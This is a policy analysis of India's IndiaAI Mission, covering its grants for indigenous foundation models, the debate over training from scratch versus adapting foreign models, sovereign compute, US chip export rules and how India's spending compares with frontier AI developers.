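Tech Observer listed Soket among four developers whose models were launched at the February 2026 summit, but the mission released Soket's EKA-1 only in November. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) describes it as an open model covering English and all 22 of India's scheduled languages. In 2025 Soket was to serve defence, health care and education, but by the time of the release its chief executive spoke of banking, financial services and cybersecurity. In December 2025 Soket and IIT Gandhinagar released Project EKA's *EKA_PretrainingIndicCorpus_v1* (2025), a 458-gigabyte collection of training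 text. Its licence forbids commercial use, so other Indian startups cannot build products on it.

Gnani has launched a speech-to-speech model, which the government counts among the mission's results. At the February summit it also presented Vachana, a pair of systems that turn speech into text and text into speech. Particle News' *india showcases three sovereign ai models at delhi summit* reported that Vachana was already processing about 10 million calls a day, which suggests it is useful. None of the announcements identifies any of these systems as the promised 14-billion-parameter model.

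Gan AI has released nothing under its own name that matches its proposal. But on 26 November 2026, Chariot Artificial Intelligence launched a language model and a text-to-speech model, both called Chariot-1. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) calls Chariot one of the first four teams selected. Those four were Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI, so Chariot is probably Gan AI under a new name.

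BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, received far more money than any other developer. It was to get Rs 988.6 crore for a model of up to one trillion parameters, Entrepreneur reported. That is four times Sarvam's support and two thirds of the Rs 1,500 crore that Agarwal (2025), in *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*, gives for all eight developers added in September 2025. BharatGen has not released a trillion-parameter model, and Param2, which it developed with Nvidia, is less than 2 per cent of that size. However, the grant was for a model of "up to" a trillion parameters, so BharatGen could build smaller ones first, and the money may pay for several years of work.

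Avataar AI, chosen in the same round, has launched a video generation model. ZenteiQ, also from that round, released two models called Dhīr in November, with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, that can run on a phone without an internet connection. They required much less computing than a 120-billion-parameter model and may be more useful in places with poor coverage.

### Training from scratch or adapting a foreign model

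Instead of training a model from scratch, a developer can download an open-weight model and continue its training on Indian text. The original developer has already paid for the long first stage, in which the model learns grammar, facts and programming. According to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which presents a small Tamil model trained from scratch, most open Tamil models are adaptations. One of them, Tamil-LLaMA, added 16,000 Tamil tokens to Meta's Llama 2. Sarvam also adapted an existing model, the French Mistral Small, to make Sarvam-M, which it released in May 2025, a month after the government selected the company.

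The best technical argument for training a model from scratch is that one designed mainly for English tends to break Indian words into many small pieces, called tokens, each of which takes computing time. Chariot's developers mapped 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters so that the model could use what the languages have in common. They report needing up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's system for the same Indian text, and a 5 to 8 per cent improvement in Indian languages for the same amount of computing. Developers can add tokens to an existing model, as Tamil-LLaMA's did, but the model then has to learn them late in its training.

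Sarvam's supporters also cited privacy and national security. The privacy argument is weak, because an open-weight model running on Indian servers does not send data abroad, whoever trained it. The security argument is stronger, since someone who downloads a model cannot easily find out what went into it. Sarvam also argues that it now knows how to prepare data and train large models, but that knowledge will be worth the cost mainly if the company goes on to train better ones.

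Those who favour adapting existing models mostly argue that it takes fewer resources. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, recommend small models and fine-tuning, a light form of adaptation, for countries short of power and water. They estimate that running 1,024 GPUs in a relatively inefficient Indian data centre would cause 13,795 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. At that rate, the chips granted to Sarvam would cause about 27,600 tonnes if they all ran for the full six months.

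Developers who adapt existing models can also produce text in Indian languages on a very large scale. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia's researchers used another model to translate English documents into Indian languages before training their open Nemotron model further. They generated about 2.5 trillion tokens for 12 languages, a fifth of the total Sarvam used to train its 105B model. But translated documents teach a model Indian languages without teaching it much about India, so they would not address Kalika Bali's complaint at the summit that existing models reflect an outsider's view of the country.

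The results so far favour adaptation for general ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Sarvam could have adapted after its release in August 2025, scored 33 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 18 for Sarvam's 105B model. An adapted version would probably have kept most of that lead. Sarvam's new models scored higher than Sarvam-M, which got 8, but that comparison is less fair because they came almost a year later and had a much larger computing budget. Training from scratch could still have produced a better model for Indian languages, but establishing that would take an independent test of Sarvam's models against a well-adapted foreign one.

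On 17 November 2026 Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan said that India could become a "digital colony" by exporting data and importing intelligence, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported. The same day Sarvam, which plans a trillion-parameter model of its own, opened Token Factory, a service that sells access to its own and foreign models running on GPUs in India. Several of the foreign models are Chinese, according to Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*. They think it legitimate to ask why a company with subsidised GPUs is building a business on these models, but they put more of the blame on the government, for backing a few chosen companies without developing an industry around them. Token Factory meets Raghavan's objection to sending data abroad, but Sarvam evidently expects many of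 its customers to want another company's model.

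## The case for sovereign compute and India's distance from the frontier

People who call for "sovereign" computing may want chips located in India, chips that Indian companies or the state own, a supply of chips that no foreign government can cut off, or control over the AI models themselves. The IndiaAI Mission does well on location, fairly well on ownership and models, and badly on supply.

Companies also now use the word "sovereign" to sell AI factories, clouds and language models. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) describe how this lets the sellers decide what the word means. They compare it to the concessions through which British and American oil companies controlled land in the Middle East in the twentieth century. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies took a resource out of their host countries, whereas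 AI companies offer to build one there. But a government that pays for "sovereign" chips still has to ask what it could do if the seller, or the seller's government, stopped cooperating.

### What India controls

Location is the easiest of the four to achieve and gives the least control. A chip in Mumbai falls under Indian law, and data sent to it can stay in the country. But storing data locally does not stop a foreign company from managing it, as Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI*. A data centre that Google or Microsoft runs in India meets the location standard as easily as one run by Yotta.

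Keeping the work in India also affects the environment. Syed and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs would emit 33 times as much carbon dioxide in India as it would on Sweden's hydroelectric and nuclear power. With evaporative cooling, it would also use 22.9 million litres of water a year. At that rate, all 38,231 of the mission's GPUs would use less than 1 per cent of the 150 billion litres that Indian data centres consumed in 2024. That amount could still matter in a district already short of water.

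Indian companies own most of the mission's chips, so a foreign cloud company cannot cut off Indian users by closing their accounts. The exceptions are probably the Amazon and Google accelerators that Business Standard lists among the mission's hardware, since both companies mostly rent out their own chips. Indian owners also have commercial interests and may rent idle GPUs to foreigners. A publicly owned machine would give the state more control. Japan has one, ABCI 3.0, which has 6,128 H200s and opened to users in January 2025, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Its rated speed of 6.22 exaflops is more than five times that of the system India has ordered for Delhi, if the two countries measure speed in the same way.

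The mission's grants for developing models have produced a more useful kind of control. Sarvam holds the weights of its models, knows what went into them and can change them without anyone's permission. Singh and Sengupta warn that such control can weaken after release, as developers update a model, retrain it on users' feedback and connect it to foreign services. They think India lacks a coordinated way to manage models through these changes.

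### What Washington can withhold

American companies design most of the advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. The United States can therefore restrict India's supply regardless of who owns the data centres. It nearly did so in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that sorted countries into three groups, with India in the middle one. The United States and 18 allies would have had unrestricted access to chips, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, would have had none.

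The rule measured exports in "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each calculation. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, BIS would normally have approved exports to a middle-group country until they reached 790 million units between 2025 and 2027, and refused any beyond that. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the allocation was worth about 50,000 H100s. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* notes that a country could double its allocation through an agreement with Washington. The limit did not apply to companies with a special US approval.

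Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* argues that the framework's national cap was far above Indian demand and that India could have obtained all the chips it wanted for several years. This was right about the mission, whose 38,231 GPUs include many weaker than an H100, but it looks less safe for the private sector. Yotta's current plan for 95,000 GPUs would have used nearly twice the cap even if each chip counted as only one H100, and the newer chips it wants would count for more.

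In May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Indian cloud companies were relieved, but industry leaders also called for more self-reliance, according to India Business & Trade's *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms*. The rule stayed on the books until 19 November 2026, when BIS rescinded it as part of a new rule on remote access to chips.

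The new rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where US officials fear that buyers will divert chips to China. India is not one of the five, so its companies can apparently keep buying as before. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that another part of the rule applies to data centres everywhere. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres, and the control also covers some changes of use after the sale. An Indian supplier seeking foreign customers for its idle GPUs therefore has to consider American rules about who those customers are, even though it owns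 the chips and keeps them in India.

The rules for the five countries also show that ownership and security of supply can conflict. American companies can still send chips to their own operations there without a licence if they meet certain conditions. If the United States put India on the same list, an American cloud company might find it easier to import chips into India than Yotta would.

The best security argument for having GPUs in India is that those already running would keep working after a new export ban until they broke or became obsolete, giving India a few years to adjust. Takshashila argued in 2025 that buying "sovereign" computing deserved reconsideration, because Indian companies were free to import what they needed. That freedom depends on American policy, which changes often. Officials drafted and withdrew another export rule in early 2026, according to 3DTested's *US govt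 revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Some American lawmakers want chips to report their own location, and IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will make certain overseas cloud providers verify where their chips are. A stock of chips in India is useful insurance against such changes. But chips that companies buy for commercial reasons provide the same insurance as subsidised ones, so the argument supports having GPUs in India more than it supports this subsidy.

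In the long term, India aims to design its own chips, and Vaishnaw has spoken of having Indian GPUs by 2029. Takshashila thinks rapid progress is highly unlikely because India relies heavily on foreign design software and machinery. Even China, after a long state campaign, was one or two generations behind. Takshashila puts Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 teraflops (trillion operations a second), against 2,250 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An Indian company would probably also need a foreign factory to make an advanced design. The November rule makes it harder for such factories to show that an advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip if its designer lacks US approval. An Indian GPU could reduce what the country pays Nvidia but still leave India subject to American export rules.

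### Who gains from the subsidy

The simplest argument for the subsidy is that it helps people who could not otherwise afford GPUs. At the May 2025 price, the average approved project's 39,000 GPU-hours would cost Rs 60 lakh on H100s. The full subsidy would cover Rs 24 lakh of that, or about $28,000, which is a large sum for a university laboratory but not for a startup that has raised several million dollars.

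But such projects get little of the money. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), by Bharath Reddy and Sridhar Krishna, reports that over 85 per cent of some Rs 1,100 crore in computing subsidies went to Indian generative AI models. That leaves about Rs 165 crore for everyone else. The paper describes the subsidies as "disbursed", but they exceed the whole mission's spending in its budget table, so they were probably only approved. The access argument is sound, but it justifies only a small part of what the mission does.

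The same table shows how slowly the mission has spent its budget. It used Rs 19.24 crore of the Rs 551.75 crore it was due to get in 2024–25. The government cut its estimate for 2025–26 from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore, and budgeted Rs 1,000 crore for the year after. Even if the mission spends both sums in full, it will have used less than 18 per cent of its five-year budget in three years. Reddy and Krishna add that the pillars other than computing seem to receive little attention.

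### Chips or data

*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), by Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, builds on their analysis. Sahdev judges a subsidy by asking whether what it pays for would happen without it. Computing gets cheaper every year whether or not India pays for it, but human-made material in Indian languages is getting scarcer because machine-written text is filling the web and small languages are losing their last fluent speakers. Privacy rules are also making data more expensive to collect. Sahdev would keep some support for computing but spend additional money on recording unwritten languages and scanning court records, university theses and All India Radio's tapes.

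Falling prices partly support this. Prabhakar and colleagues cite a fall of more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024 in the cost of querying an AI system at a fixed level of performance. But that is the cost of matching an old model. Takshashila says the computing used for large models has doubled about every ten months since 2015, so a developer trying to keep up needs more of it each year. Sahdev also objects that the state is buying GPUs that will soon be scrap. This objection applies more to the new five-year terms than to the first three rounds, when suppliers bore the risk of obsolescence.

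Singh and Sengupta offer a way to think about the balance. In their model, a country's control over AI models, M, depends on its spending on models, x, and on its capacities in data, D, and computing, C, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC, up to a maximum of 1

Here *a* measures how much capacity each rupee buys, and because of the exponential, each additional rupee adds less than the one before. The last term multiplies data by computing, and θ measures how much the two depend on each other. New GPUs therefore add little where data is scarce, and a country gains more from another rupee spent on data if it already has more computing. Singh and Sengupta conclude that a government should divide its money so that the last rupee spent on each item adds equally to sovereignty.

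The mission's budget gives computing 23 times as much as datasets. This ratio is not necessarily a mistake, because GPUs cost far more than scanners and microphones, and the values of *a* and θ are hard to know. But with many GPUs idle, Sahdev's case for spending any additional money on datasets is strong. Moving a tenth of the compute budget to datasets would more than triple their funding.

Serving India's languages is also the best reason to subsidise Indian developers. Foreign companies have little commercial reason to serve Konkani speakers, and Sarvam's speech system had its largest lead over Google's in Konkani. Better results in Konkani will require recordings at least as much as chips.

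### Whether India needs large models

In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) argue that India can be sovereign without matching the largest models, provided it can inspect, adapt and run the systems it uses. They reject both copying the American and Chinese programmes and merely putting local interfaces on foreign AI. Their group at IIT Madras wants developers to settle what a system must do, ask whether the task needs AI, and then choose the smallest model that can do it with a tested margin of safety. They would also cap total resource use, since greater efficiency can lead people to use more AI overall.

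This works well for a service with a clear purpose, such as answering farmers' questions by phone. It works less well for research or programming, where users keep finding tasks that nobody specified in advance. The white paper acknowledges help from Claude, Anthropic's large general-purpose model. Small models often learn from the outputs of large ones, so a frugal programme depends on someone else continuing to train large models and letting others build on them. Ravindran and colleagues do call access to computing India's major constraint, which is a stronger argument for cheap GPU time for many users than for a few very large grants.

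### The distance from the frontier

Other critics compare the mission with the spending of the largest AI companies. BasisPoint Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI* compares the mission's $1.2 billion with one major developer's GPU bill of $32–52 billion, enough for about 1.3 million GPUs at an assumed $25,000 to $40,000 each. It concludes that India cannot win by owning computing and should instead help people get access to it. More recent comparisons, with one exception, show a wider gap.

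| Measure | India | Elsewhere | India's figure as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | IndiaAI Mission over five years: $1.25 billion | Anthropic's future commitments: about $895 billion | 0.14% |
| Chips | Mission total: 38,231 "onboarded" | Stargate UAE campus: 2.5 million planned | 1.5% |
| GPU time for one developer | Sarvam's grant: 17.7 million H100 hours | Training DeepSeek V3: 2.788 million H800 hours | 635% |

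Anthropic's commitments are mostly for computing and infrastructure, and Fortune reported them from a securities filing in November 2026. OpenAI and Nvidia are among the backers of the Emirati campus that Syed and colleagues describe. Both figures are for future spending or construction, but even a large shortfall in either would leave India far behind.

India's largest grant is also small by these standards. BharatGen's Rs 988.6 crore (about $115 million) would buy about 65 million H100 hours at the May 2025 price if all of it were spent on GPU time. At the 2024 summit, Sambit Sahu gave an example in which training a model like GPT-4 took about 54 million GPU hours. The grant could therefore pay for roughly one training run on the scale of a leading 2023 model, with little left for staff, data or failed attempts.

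DeepSeek is the exception in the table. Sarvam received more than six times the GPU time that DeepSeek reported for training V3, an open-weight model it released in December 2024. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, which can use a lot of computing. Sarvam still had enough GPU time for a run of that size, though its main training runs probably needed less than a third of V3's GPU time.

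Chinese developers have since come much closer to the frontier. By mid-2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, independent assessments placed the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba had joined DeepSeek among the leaders. They did this even though the United States restricts chip sales to China far more tightly than sales to India. Some Chinese companies evaded the controls, and a US congressional committee accused DeepSeek of using restricted chips, so Chinese developers had more chips than their official supply suggests. They also needed less money than their American rivals. Private AI investment in 2024 was $9.3 billion in China and $109.1 billion in the United States. But China's total for that year was more than seven times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget.

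A lack of chips therefore cannot fully explain India's gap. Founders and researchers who spoke to Business Standard (2026) also thought that subsidised computing alone was unlikely to close it.

### Hosting chips and developing models

Private companies may soon bring far more computing to India than the mission has. Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reports that Yotta plans to order 50,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips and 45,000 of its current GB300s. Compute Forecast's *Yotta's $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India's AI Race* puts the cost at six times the mission's budget. HCLTech plans a $4.4 billion data centre in Odisha with Sarvam and the state government, according to Hsiao (2026) in *India's HCLTech plans US$4.4B AI data center*. AM Intelligence has ordered 9,000 Vera Rubin systems, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *India's AI buildout accelerates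 as Vera Rubin demand meets data center expansion*.

Reliance, the parent of Jio, is planning a large AI data centre at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) notes that Reliance's projects depend on Nvidia's chips, as do those of Yotta, Sarvam and the engineering group L&T. More private data centres will therefore not make India's supply of chips more independent. They may also arrive late. Ruchica S's *Nvidia After Jensen Huang. Are India's AI Chip Deals on Track?* reports that a separate Yotta project with 20,736 chips had already fallen behind schedule by November 2026.

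If companies do invest billions in GPUs for commercial customers, the state has less reason to guarantee suppliers an income, as its new terms do. Reddy and Krishna expect the data-centre tax cuts in the 2026 budget to affect demand for Indian data centres much more broadly than the mission's subsidies. The case for helping users is different, because private data centres rent their chips to the highest bidder, and a Tamil-language research group will seldom outbid a foreign AI company.

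Hosting chips is also a different business from developing frontier models. A host needs land, electricity, cooling, network engineers and a lot of credit, and it earns rent. A frontier developer needs researchers who have trained large models before, good data and enough money to continue after failed experiments, and it keeps the model and the income the model earns. An American company could rent all 95,000 of Yotta's planned GPUs, train a model in Delhi and move the weights to California. India would gain rent, tax revenue and some skilled jobs, but no control over the model.

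An Indian developer could use the same chips. Even if each were only as fast as the GPUs in Sahu's example, 95,000 of them in one cluster would finish that training run in about 24 days. But the developer would have to pay for the time and know how to use the cluster. The government could make such use more likely by requiring data centres that receive tax cuts to reserve some GPU time for Indian developers and researchers.
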